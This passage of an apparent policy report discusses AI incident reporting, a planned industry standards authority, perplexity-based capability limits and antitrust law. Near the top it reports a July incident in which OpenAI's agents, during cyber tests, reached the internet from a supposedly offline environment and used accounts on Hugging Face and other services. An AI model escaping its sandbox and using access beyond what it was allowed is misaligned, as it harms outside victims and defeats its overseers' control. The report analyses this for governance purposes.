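| 20 July, OpenAI connects its models to the break-in | 24 July | 19 August | 18 October |

If the deadlines are counted from 20 July, OpenAI easily met the public ones. It published preliminary findings the next day and a technical report, which also covered repairs, on 26 August, more than seven weeks before the final deadline. Some of the other victims waited longer for news. On 28 July, OpenAI (2026) reported that its models had used accounts on four other services and that it was still notifying service owners as its review continued.

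The 72-hour deadline for telling customers would have applied mainly to Hugging Face. It published its first notice about three days after containing the attack, when it was still assessing whether the agents had reached customers' data. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, a fuller account on 27 July added details about customer content. The 72 hours start from a "credible" exposure, so a company that investigates slowly gets more time before it must tell its customers.

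An earlier start would have mattered much more, because a report due on 2 July would have reached SAFE nine days before the break-in at Hugging Face. However, OpenAI knew of no outside victim at that point, so only the near-miss clause could have required a report. The staff who saw the alert had also decided that the tests could continue, so they would have been unlikely to report a near miss.

A more precise trigger would leave less to their judgement. SAFE could require a report whenever an agent reaches the internet from an environment that is supposed to be offline. OpenAI's team saw this happen in late May, about six weeks before the break-in. Having to file a report would have made somebody write down what the agent had done and find out how, though it would not have stopped the tests by itself.

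### Why pilots report their own mistakes

SAFE is modeled on the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a NASA program through which pilots and others in aviation voluntarily and confidentially report safety problems. According to TinyFish (2026), a technology newsletter, the system has received more than a million reports over several decades without exposing a reporter's identity. The number of reports is strong evidence that people will use such a system, but it does not show how many accidents the system has prevented.

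Pilots have an incentive to report their mistakes to NASA, because doing so can spare them a fine. Suppose a pilot misunderstands an instruction and climbs to the wrong altitude. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, might learn of the mistake from other sources and impose a fine, but it waives the fine if the pilot reported the mistake to NASA within ten days. NASA removes the pilot's name before anyone else sees the report and returns the identifying slip as proof of filing. The protection does not cover crimes, deliberate violations or accidents.

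SAFE offers companies no such bargain. Suppose the lesson from a near miss would be worth $50,000 to each of 120 other firms, or $6 million in total, but reporting it would cost the company an expected $500,000 in legal costs and lost business. The report is worthwhile for the group, but the company already knows the lesson and gains nothing by sharing it, so a purely self-interested company would stay silent.

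Julien Soriano, a security executive at NVIDIA, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that companies wanted to share. Security teams routinely exchange information about attackers, as the Frontier Model Forum's members do in private. A warning about a criminal group makes the sender look vigilant, but a SAFE report describes the sender's own failure.

TinyFish considers the lack of legal protection a serious flaw. The draft states that "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights", so a company that preserves detailed records for SAFE may have to hand them to someone who sues it. Full immunity would be unfair to victims such as Hugging Face, and aviation does not offer it either. Protecting only near misses would be a better compromise, since nobody has been harmed and the report is mainly useful for what others can learn from it.

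A consortium cannot grant that protection by itself. The FAA's offer is valuable to pilots because the FAA can otherwise punish them. If LawAI is right that existing state laws may not cover incidents like the one in July, a regulator would have few penalties to waive for AI companies. A legal duty to report serious incidents, combined with leniency for firms that voluntarily report near misses, would come closer to the aviation model than SAFE does.

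Anonymity is also harder to provide for AI developers. Any of thousands of pilots could have written a report about flying at the wrong altitude, but only a handful of companies could have written one about an advanced unreleased model that escaped from a cyber test. SAFE's draft is weak on both enforcement and anonymity, which are two of the seven features that *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) uses to analyse reporting systems.

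Boitano's comparison with flight recorders mixes two parts of aviation safety. Investigators have legal powers to recover flight recorders after accidents, while NASA's reporting system relies on people to describe events that might otherwise go unrecorded. SAFE is meant to collect the detailed evidence of an accident investigation, but companies are free not to join.

### Governance since the launch

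When the alliance launched, noze found no detailed governance, named leaders, joint roadmap or calendar. Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation*, found it "a little troubling" that NVIDIA largely directed the group.

NVIDIA handed the alliance to the Linux Foundation on 2 September. A neutral host should make it easier for NVIDIA's competitors to contribute. Virtualization & Cloud Review's report on the handover mentions neutral governance but no charter, board or voting rules, so it is unclear how much control NVIDIA has given up.

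SAFE needs its own safeguards because it would hold damaging information about its members. The draft recommends independent governance in which no vendor controls the findings. According to TinyFish's analysis in August, however, reports would go to the alliance, whose members include competitors of the reporting company and firms that sell security services. CrowdStrike, for example, helped write the draft and advised OpenAI on its response to the July incident. That experience is useful for drafting, but a company might hesitate to report its failures to a body that its rivals and suppliers help run. NASA has no such conflict because it doesn't fine pilots or compete with airlines.

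In early September, the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still listed SAFE as its current request for comments. It is unclear how many comments the drafters have received, whether they have changed the text since August, or when companies might be able to file reports.

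## The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic stayed out of the Open Secure AI Alliance, but they are working on another body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). It is modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. FINRA is a **self-regulatory organisation**, an industry body that writes rules for its members and can discipline them. It can fine a company or stop it from selling a product, which none of the existing AI consortia can do. But FINRA's power comes from federal law, and the three AI companies reportedly plan to start without the government.

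### From an essay to a private plan

The idea became prominent on 14 July 2026, when Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published an essay. Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, proposed a standards body under federal oversight that would work as follows:

1. The body chooses a set of benchmarks, and any model that scores above certain thresholds counts as a frontier model. Models below the thresholds are exempt.
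2. Developers of frontier models voluntarily submit them for testing up to 30 days before release. The tests cover dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and deception.
3. Once the tests have proved effective, passing them becomes a condition of releasing a frontier model in the United States.

Industry would provide most of the money, since large-scale testing needs expensive experts and computing power. Hassabis wanted most board members to be independent and hoped the body would be running by the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

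The companies had a recent reason to want predictable rules. In June, the government used an export-control order to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models, and Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no established procedure.

The three companies' leaders initially favoured different designs. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration that could block releases from the agency's first day. Sam Altman of OpenAI preferred an international forum modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The private body they now plan would have less government authority behind it than either proposal.

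At first the government seemed interested. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees FINRA, would also have overseen the AI body. But a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly advised President Trump against the idea (CNN's account of the talks is *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, Gold, 2026).

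The companies went ahead anyway. Much of what has appeared about their plan comes from people whom reporters did not name:

| Claim | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's chief wants a body like FINRA | Hassabis, in his own essay |
| OpenAI is working on a standards body with Google and Anthropic | OpenAI, on 15 September |
| The three were already in talks before Amodei called for coordination on 12 September | Unnamed sources |
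| The body will start without government oversight, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027 | Unnamed sources |
| Its tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Unnamed sources |
| It will set rules for testing, incident reports and auditors | Unnamed sources |

The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports OpenAI's confirmation. The claims about the earlier talks come from The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*, and those about the launch come from its 24 September article, *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The project's existence is therefore well established, but its details could easily change.

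### The intended remit

The fullest summary of the September report is in Chinese. According to 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, an article on the financial news site Wallstreetcn, the authority would have four tasks:

- support tests by outsiders before a developer releases a model;
- set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents;
- specify what developers must do to keep the voluntary safety promises they have already made;
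- set qualifications for independent auditors.

The third task would make promises such as the White House commitments easier to monitor. The fourth could counter auditors' incentive to be lenient, since they could lose their qualification for passing an unsafe model. This would work only if the authority were willing to disqualify an auditor for being too lenient with Google, OpenAI or Anthropic, the companies that founded it.

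The working group has not settled who will run the tests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, already runs some tests. Some members think CAISI lacks the resources for the job and want to add more, but they have not decided whether the authority should run the additional tests itself.

Membership is also open. The group does not expect the first round of evaluations to cover Meta or many developers of open models, though the standards could apply to them once their models cross the capability threshold. Because the authority would set that threshold, its founders could influence which of their rivals must be tested. Reports on the plan do not explain how the authority would enforce anything.

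The candidates for its senior posts include people from outside the three companies. Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to Trump, and Arati Prabhakar, who directed science policy in the Biden White House, are candidates to lead it. Candidates for scientific adviser include Beth Barnes, who founded the AI evaluation group METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI but also sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Another Chinese report, 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026), says the companies approached Krishnan about the job of chief executive. The group had not yet contacted everyone on its list.

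Reporting on the plan largely stops at the end of September. By early December the companies had not publicly announced a charter, a chief executive or a launch date, so a start in early 2027 looks more likely than one this year.

### Where FINRA gets its power

FINRA is a private non-profit funded by its members' fees (Constellation Research, *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?*, 2026). It licenses brokers, monitors the markets for manipulation and resolves disputes between brokers and their customers. At the end of 2023, it oversaw about 3,300 firms and 630,000 individual brokers.

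Federal law requires almost every firm that trades securities with the American public to belong to FINRA, so a firm that dislikes the rules cannot leave FINRA and keep doing that business. FINRA's examiners visit each firm at least once every four years and can demand documents and testimony. Someone who refuses to answer can lose the right to work in the industry.

The SEC oversees FINRA. FINRA must submit each proposed rule to the SEC, which publishes it for comment and can reject it. A firm that FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. In November 2024 an appeals court enforced this oversight by stopping FINRA from expelling the firm Alpine Securities through a fast-track procedure before the SEC had reviewed the decision.

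| | FINRA | A private AI authority |
|---|---|---|
| **Membership** | Compulsory by law | A developer can decline to join, or leave |
| **Rules** | The SEC must approve most of them | The authority's own board decides |
| **Inspection** | Examiners can demand records and testimony | Members allow what they have agreed to in a contract |
| **Fines** | Binding, with a right of appeal | Payable only if members have agreed to them in advance |
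| **Expulsion** | The firm must stop dealing with the public | The developer loses a badge and keeps selling |

Contracts could fill some of these gaps. Each founder could deposit $500 million with a bank and agree to forfeit part of it if auditors found a serious breach. That would let the authority impose real fines without a new law, but the companies would have to agree to it while they could still choose a weaker scheme. Agreements between rivals to punish one another also raise antitrust questions. Amodei has asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, and chatbot subscribers have already sued over the companies' public support for a slowdown.

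A contract cannot bind a company that does not sign it. If the authority makes its members wait 30 days for test results, Meta can release a competing model in the meantime. Hassabis wanted his rules to cover frontier models from every country, but without a law, a private authority could not keep an untested Chinese model out of the American market. The more business its members lose this way, the more reason they have to weaken the tests or leave.

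### How well FINRA works

*The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) provides the best-known evidence on brokers' conduct. It follows about 1.2 million financial advisers between 2005 and 2015, using FINRA's public register of brokers. The register includes customer complaints that ended in a payment, regulators' penalties and dismissals after allegations of wrongdoing.

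About 7 per cent of the advisers had a record of misconduct, and they were about five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. Roughly half of the advisers who committed misconduct lost their jobs, but 44 per cent of those joined another firm in the industry within a year. Nearly three-quarters of offenders were therefore still in the industry a year later. Some firms readily hired offenders that others had fired, so strict firms were partly moving bad advisers to their competitors.

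This is a poor result for FINRA. It shows that many repeat offenders can stay in business even when membership is compulsory and the regulator can bar people from the industry. But misconduct might be much more common without FINRA, and Egan, Matvos and Seru had no comparable group of unregulated brokers to test this. Some entries on the register are also too minor to justify ending a career.

FINRA's critics blame a lack of will. Kahn reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of favouring the brokerages that fund it. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises firms involved in securities lawsuits, examined FINRA's new power to label high-risk brokerages as "restricted". FINRA did not label any firms in the first year, though SLCG thought at least 13 deserved it. SLCG's clients may profit from stricter regulation of brokers, but its finding that FINRA labelled no firms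 does not depend on its judgement.

Brad Bennett, FINRA's former head of enforcement, has said that its fines are too low and that some large firms find it cheaper to pay one occasionally than to comply. In 2021 FINRA imposed its largest fine to that point, $57 million, on the trading app Robinhood for misleading customers and other failures. The fine was about 3 per cent of Robinhood's revenue that year. If a firm could expect such a fine once every five years, it would pay an average of $11.4 million a year, and a compliance programme that cost $20 million a year would not pay for itself.

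A fine of that size would matter even less to a leading AI developer, whose revenue is many times larger than Robinhood's was.

FINRA's public register may be the easiest of its tools to copy. Egan, Matvos and Seru could measure misconduct only because anyone can look up a broker's history. With its members' consent, an AI authority could publish a similar register of every incident, failed test and late report, naming the developer, without needing a new law. This would conflict with the anonymity that encourages companies to report near misses, so the register would have to be limited to events in which someone outside the company was harmed.

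### Can rivals agree on a number?

Members of a standards authority have to agree on how to measure AI systems before the authority can limit what those systems do. OpenAI and Anthropic have recently tried to reach such an agreement in public.

On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of a measure called perplexity. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argued that developers should use this measure to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards. It proposed common limits, based partly on perplexity, that a developer would not cross until it had reached a set milestone in its ability to understand and monitor its models. On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in an essay that OpenAI had paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September, despite the harm to its competitive position.

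**Perplexity** measures how well a language model predicts text it has not seen before. At each point in a passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. If it always gives the correct token a probability of one half, its perplexity is 2, as though it were choosing between two equally likely options. If that probability is always one quarter, its perplexity is 4. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

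OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, known as the loss, measured on its own unpublished code. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems once the loss had fallen to about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1. This seems a small change for such a large gain in ability, so a limit would have to be precise to the second decimal place.

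The case for perplexity is that it tracks the process that most of a model's other abilities depend on. Ordinary benchmarks become useless when models get nearly every question right, but models can usually still get better at predicting text. Perplexity also improves when a company learns to use its computers more efficiently, which a cap on computing power would miss. In the commentary *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers perplexity a good candidate for one measure among several.

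On 4 December Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied with Anthropic's own loss figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He called loss an excellent research tool but objected to basing a limit on it, partly because it misses much of what makes a model capable. Developers measure loss after pretraining, when a model learns to predict text, but before reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results on tasks such as writing code. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, so a limit on loss would have treated them as equals, even though they score 127 and 142.5 on a capability index that Anthropic uses.

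Kaplan also argued that a limit on loss would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which he thought might be more dangerous. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov roughly estimates how much progress could continue this way. Among open-weight models with the same perplexity, capability rose 52 per cent as fast as it did among the best open-weight models overall (95 per cent confidence interval: 35 to 75 per cent). If frontier models follow the same pattern, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that the result fully transfers, and companies under a cap would presumably put far more effort into the later stages of training, so the slowdown could be smaller.

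A developer could also evade a limit by stopping its official pretraining just below the limit and continuing much the same training under another name.

Kaplan also pointed out that the companies' figures are not comparable, because each company tests on its own code. Even on identical text, the result depends on how a model divides the text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a program equally well, each with a total loss of 1,000. If one divides the program into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,250, the first has a loss of 1.0 per token and the second 0.8. Measuring loss per character would solve this problem. The developers would also need a common test text that none of them had trained on, and an outside party to keep it secret and run the test.

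The planned authority could serve as an outside verifier. Hassabis's essay already called for a standards body to develop its own secret tests so that developers could not train their models to pass them. The Altman and Brockman essay names no outside verifier, while Kaplan's reply suggests placing independent evaluators inside the companies.

The exchange is moderately encouraging. Within two weeks, two competitors published data that help each other judge how far ahead they are, and Kaplan offered to collaborate on shared measures. Their positions are also closer than they first appear, since Pachocki's limits would also use measurements other than loss. But neither has accepted a limit that would stop a particular model, and Google, the third partner, is missing from Kaplan's comparison. Agreement will be harder once the companies have to choose numbers, because each limit will constrain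 some of them sooner than others.

### Self-regulation without a regulator

Many critics think the companies should not write these rules at all. Nader Henein, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, called self-regulation "not viable" because of its conflicts of interest. Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, written by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy for the Council on Foreign Relations, compares the arrangement with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when the companies that issued bonds paid the agencies that rated them. FINRA tries to limit such conflicts by giving public representatives more seats on its board than the industry has, but Nguyen and colleagues doubt that this is enough.

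Under an alternative proposal, only funders outside the industry would pay for writing the standards, companies would pay for shared testing equipment, and independent institutions would evaluate the models. Companies would also have to commit money and access to their models for several years in a single agreement, so that none could quietly withdraw either one after a bad result. A private authority could adopt all of this voluntarily. Relying on outside funding for the standards would be the hardest part, because the founders would have to give up control over the standards they are setting up the authority to write.

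Security is another problem. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a body with early access to every leading developer's models would be one of the world's most attractive targets for spies. Someone who broke into it might learn the weaknesses of several companies' models at once.

Smaller competitors have a different complaint. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails but objected to who would write them. Hassabis's threshold partly addresses his complaint, because a developer of weaker models would avoid the cost of the tests. But if business customers came to expect the authority's approval, an exempt developer might have no way to obtain it.

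Developers of open models have a stronger case. Hassabis wants developers to work with the standards body on serious flaws discovered after release. Google can fix Gemini on its own computers within hours, but Mistral cannot recall copies of an open model that people have already downloaded. The same rule would therefore be much harder for an open developer to follow, and a strict version could make open release impossible. That may be justified for the most dangerous models, but a body founded by three companies that keep their best models closed is poorly placed to decide whether it is.

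The main reply to all these critics is that no American regulator is ready to do the work. The White House order stalled, and Trump has dismissed warnings about AI's dangers as "hoaxes". CAISI's director resigned in July after about three months. According to 李, the White House told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government got any more involved. Developers could therefore spend years testing their own models by their own rules while waiting for a public regulator.

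This is a good argument for starting now, but not for a permanent private arrangement. A private body could make a public regulator less likely if politicians decide that the problem is already being handled. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum said that companies and policymakers sometimes create a new organisation to answer public concern without solving the problem. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, accepted the practical case for starting with voluntary rules, but wanted independent audits of compliance and a precise timetable for making the rules compulsory.

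*A Blueprint for Federal AI Governance*, by the advocacy group ARI, proposes one public alternative, in which a federal regulator would set binding minimum standards that could be raised but never lowered. The plan would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. A private authority could prepare for such a law by developing tests, training auditors and collecting incident reports in a common format, all of which a regulator could take over. When American nuclear operators set up their own inspection body after an accident, a federal agency already had the power to shut down their reactors. The AI companies would be setting up inspections before such an agency existed, hoping that one would follow.

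## The 2026 antitrust suit and the legal limits on joint standards

Any rule that competitors agree on also has to comply with antitrust law. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in northern California. The case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, concerns the companies' talk of slowing down, not a safety standard, but the same law limits what a consortium can ask of its members.

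### What the subscribers allege

The plaintiffs date the agreement mainly to 12 September. That day, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must improve their models more slowly. The Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind each publicly agreed within hours. The plaintiffs treat the essay as an offer and the replies as acceptance.

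They also point to a July statement in which senior employees of several AI companies described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). This is probably the "Pacing the Frontier" petition. One signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate" (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

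The plaintiffs say they are harmed because subscriptions are worth less if the models improve more slowly than they would have under competition. They want to represent all paid subscribers in the United States, and ask for three times their losses and an injunction. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

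Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, explains that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements and does not allege that the safety concerns are fake. It contains no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later Sam Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for one, and the next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs argue that the request for a waiver shows the companies knew the risk, and that going ahead without one shows intent. The first inference is weak, since a cautious company asks for permission before it agrees to anything. Lehane's statement is more useful to the plaintiffs because it confirms private contact.

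None of the four companies had commented when the Associated Press reported the suit a day later. Neither their formal answers nor any ruling has become public. Defendants in federal court normally have 21 days to respond after receiving the complaint, or 60 if they waive formal delivery, and judges often allow more. So the case is probably still at its first stage, when defendants usually ask the judge to dismiss it.

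### Agreements in restraint of trade

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bars contracts and conspiracies that restrain trade. It applies only to agreements, so two firms that independently make the same decision do not violate it. Because almost every contract restrains trade a little, courts prohibit only unreasonable restraints.

Courts condemn some kinds of agreement, such as those between competitors to fix prices, limit output or divide up customers, without asking whether they did any good, because they are so reliably harmful. Courts judge most others, including most standard-setting, under the **rule of reason**, which weighs an agreement's benefits to competition against its harm. The plaintiff first has to show that the agreement harms competition. If the defendants show that it also has a benefit, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would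 have achieved the same benefit.

Suppose a consortium's standard requires AI agents to ask permission before emailing a new address. A start-up might show that the rule makes its product hard to sell. The consortium could reply that customers buy more agents when they trust them, and the start-up could answer that a warning label would have earned the same trust.

Company lawyers are cautious because of the penalties. A private plaintiff who wins receives triple damages and can collect the whole sum from any one participant, who cannot make the others contribute. If 10 million subscribers each lost $5 a month for six months, their losses would total $300 million. The award would be $900 million, and a minor member of a consortium could in principle owe all of it.

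The subscribers face two main obstacles, the first of which is showing an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court required plaintiffs to allege facts that suggest an actual agreement, not just similar behaviour. Each chief executive can say that he gave his own opinion on a public question. The subscribers' best precedent is probably *Interstate Circuit* (1939). In that case, the manager of a cinema chain sent eight film distributors a letter that named all of them as recipients and asked them to impose minimum ticket prices on other cinemas. The distributors largely complied, and the Court held that knowingly joining such a plan could be a conspiracy even if they never met. But the distributors had changed how they did business, which a chief executive who endorses an essay has not yet done.

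The subscribers must then show that the agreement hurt them by comparing the models they got with those they would otherwise have had. A company can also have its own reasons to slow down. In July, well before Amodei's essay, Axios reported Altman's statement that the Hugging Face break-in had forced OpenAI to pause training.

Judging only by the public statements, the suit looks more likely to fail than to succeed. But if it survives a motion to dismiss, the plaintiffs can demand internal documents about those weeks of talks, which could greatly strengthen the case or end it. In a separate case about Microsoft's cloud contract with OpenAI, a federal judge in California dismissed an antitrust claim by ChatGPT users, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*. That claim rested on a different legal theory, so the ruling is weak evidence of how this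 suit will end.

### Engineers, boilers and plastic pipe

The Supreme Court largely ruled out the companies' most natural defence, that slower development is safer, in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics forbade engineers to discuss fees until a client had chosen one of them. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap, careless work and dangerous buildings. The Court rejected this defence because the Sherman Act rests on Congress's judgement that competition is good, and defendants cannot ask a court to make an exception for their industry.

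Under antitrust law, AI developers cannot justify suppressing competition by proving that competition is dangerous, even if they are right. They can still argue that a safety standard helps competition, for instance by letting customers compare products whose security they cannot judge themselves. The same security rule is therefore easier to defend as a way to inform buyers than as a way to slow competition between developers.

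*American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982) concerned a standards body whose volunteers misused its name. The society's safety code covered devices that cut off a boiler's fuel when the water runs low. McDonnell & Miller dominated the market for these devices, but a small rival, Hydrolevel, had begun to win customers with one that included a time delay. A McDonnell & Miller executive who was vice-chairman of the committee responsible for that part of the code helped draft a letter asking the society whether such a delay was acceptable. The committee's chairman drafted the reply, which implied that it was not. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen then showed the reply to customers as proof that Hydrolevel's product was unsafe.

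The society had not approved the scheme and gained nothing from it. The Court still held it liable because the reply carried the society's authority. It reasoned that liability would encourage standards bodies to monitor their volunteers. An AI consortium faces the same risk whenever a member's employee interprets its guidance. If a security vendor's representative wrote on the Coalition for Secure AI's letterhead that a competitor's product failed the guidance, the Coalition could be liable along with the vendor.

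In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel conduit abused a standards association's voting process. Indian Head made plastic conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, and wanted the National Fire Protection Association to include it in its electrical code. An expert panel approved the proposal, but it also needed the members' approval at the annual meeting. The steel conduit makers recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against it. Allied Tube alone signed up 155, including employees from unrelated divisions and a sales director's wife. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390.

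The steel companies had followed the association's rules. They also argued that because many governments adopt the code as law, their campaign was lobbying, which antitrust law protects. The Court rejected this argument, holding that companies with a financial interest in a product standard may not pack the vote and then claim immunity for the standard's effect in the market. But it approved of private standards based on objective expert judgement, under procedures that guard against bias.

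The same thing could happen with open-weight models. A consortium might require that developers be able to withdraw a dangerous model, which would rule out open release. That requirement might survive the rule of reason if security experts had shown that the risk justified it, but probably not if developers of closed models had recruited their sales staff to vote for it. OASIS Open's public record of drafts and objections would help a court tell which had happened.

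### Two statutes that limit damages

Congress has reduced the risk for some joint work but has not exempted any of it. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 extended a 1984 law on joint research to cover joint production. The Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004 added standards bodies. Both require courts to apply the rule of reason to the activities they cover. Those who notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) within 90 days are liable only for actual damages. In the earlier example, the award would fall from $900 million to $300 million.

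To qualify under the 2004 act, a standards body must develop voluntary consensus standards through open procedures that balance different interests, give participants due process and allow appeals. INCITS, which is drafting the frontier risk standard, probably meets these conditions. The six-member Frontier Model Forum almost certainly does not, because only its members take part in its decisions. Bodies in which companies pay for votes, such as the Coalition for Secure AI, are harder to classify and might have trouble showing that they balance different interests.

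Even when a standards body qualifies for protection under the 2004 act, the act expressly excludes the companies that take part, which still face triple damages. In a future case like *Hydrolevel*, it would therefore protect the mechanical engineers' society but not McDonnell & Miller.

Consortium members have a better chance of protection under the 1993 act, which covers the participants in a joint venture as well as the venture itself. Companies that jointly build a test for prompt injection could file as a research venture. But the act does not generally cover agreements that restrict a member's research outside the venture, so it could not protect a promise by companies to stop training their own models.

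### The protection for sharing threats

Companies that exchange warnings about attackers have had stronger protection. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 allows private companies to share cyber threat indicators and defensive measures with one another for security purposes without violating antitrust law. The exemption does not cover price-fixing, boycotts, or exchanges of customer lists and competitive plans.

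Congress wrote the act for older kinds of attack. Details of how someone tried to steal a model's weights clearly fit its definition of a threat indicator. A jailbreak may fit as a way of defeating a security control, but the act defines controls as protecting computer systems and the information on them. Evidence that an unreleased model could help design a pathogen almost certainly does not fit, even though it may be the most important warning a developer can give.

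The protection has also become unreliable. The act expired on 30 September 2025. Congress revived it that November and then extended it to 30 September 2026. Companies have had to base long-term arrangements on a law that Congress renews for months at a time, and anyone relying on it now would need to check that Congress has extended it again.

Without the act, sharing threat information would usually still be legal under the rule of reason. The government's 2014 statement on cybersecurity supports this view, and that October the Justice Department told the company CyberPoint that it did not intend to challenge a planned platform for exchanging such information. But neither the statement nor the department's response to CyberPoint stops a private plaintiff from suing.

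### Four agreements, from lower to higher risk

| Agreement | Probable legal treatment | What would increase the risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Sharing vulnerabilities** | Rule of reason, and exempt where the 2015 act applies | Adding prices, customers or release dates |
| **A voluntary security specification** | Rule of reason | A packed vote, or a requirement that excludes a rival for no technical reason |
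| **Refusing to deal with non-compliant firms** | Rule of reason, or condemned outright if the group controls something rivals need | Vague tests, no appeal, members with large market shares |
| **A joint pause in training** | Possibly condemned outright as a limit on output | A fixed length, penalties, or participation by all the leading developers |

Sharing information about vulnerabilities carries the least antitrust risk because it rarely changes what companies sell or charge. The Forum already limits its exchange to narrow categories of information, which reduces the remaining risk. A voluntary specification can influence products, but companies can ignore it, and customers can still buy from those that do.

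In the two-firm example, a penalty above 1 made both firms adopt the safety practice, but agreeing on a penalty also turns a specification into a possible boycott. In *Radiant Burners* (1961), a manufacturer alleged that gas companies and a trade association had refused to supply gas for its burner because it lacked the association's seal, and that the tests for the seal were not objective. The Supreme Court held that, if true, this violated the Sherman Act. Later decisions were more tolerant. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), the Court declined to treat a buying cooperative's expulsion of a member as automatically illegal, because nobody had shown that the cooperative had market power or controlled something the member needed to compete.

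Amazon, Google and Microsoft run much of the world's cloud computing, so a joint agreement to host only certified models would create a serious antitrust problem for them. Each could much more safely require the certificate on its own, even if all three ended up with the same rule, provided they had separate reasons and made no promises to one another. A consortium can therefore write a test that customers may enforce, but its members would take a legal risk by organising the enforcement together.

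A joint pause in training carries the greatest antitrust risk because it delays developers' next products. The Justice Department has treated slower innovation as an antitrust offence before. In 1969 it sued the four big American carmakers and their trade association for agreeing to hold back the development of pollution controls, and the companies settled without admitting the allegation. AI developers would be delaying a technology they consider dangerous rather than one that reduces harm. That is an important moral difference, but after *Professional Engineers* it may not help them much in court.

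Felstead (2026) took a similar view in June, before the suit, and warned that antitrust law might prevent the coordinated and verified pause that Anthropic had suggested as an option. The common limits on perplexity that OpenAI proposed in November would raise the same problem once companies promised one another to observe them. A standard that requires tests lasting 30 days is somewhere between a specification and a pause. The companies could defend the delay if the tests take that long, but not if the tests take a week and the remaining time only stops rivals from getting ahead of one another.

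### The argument over a waiver

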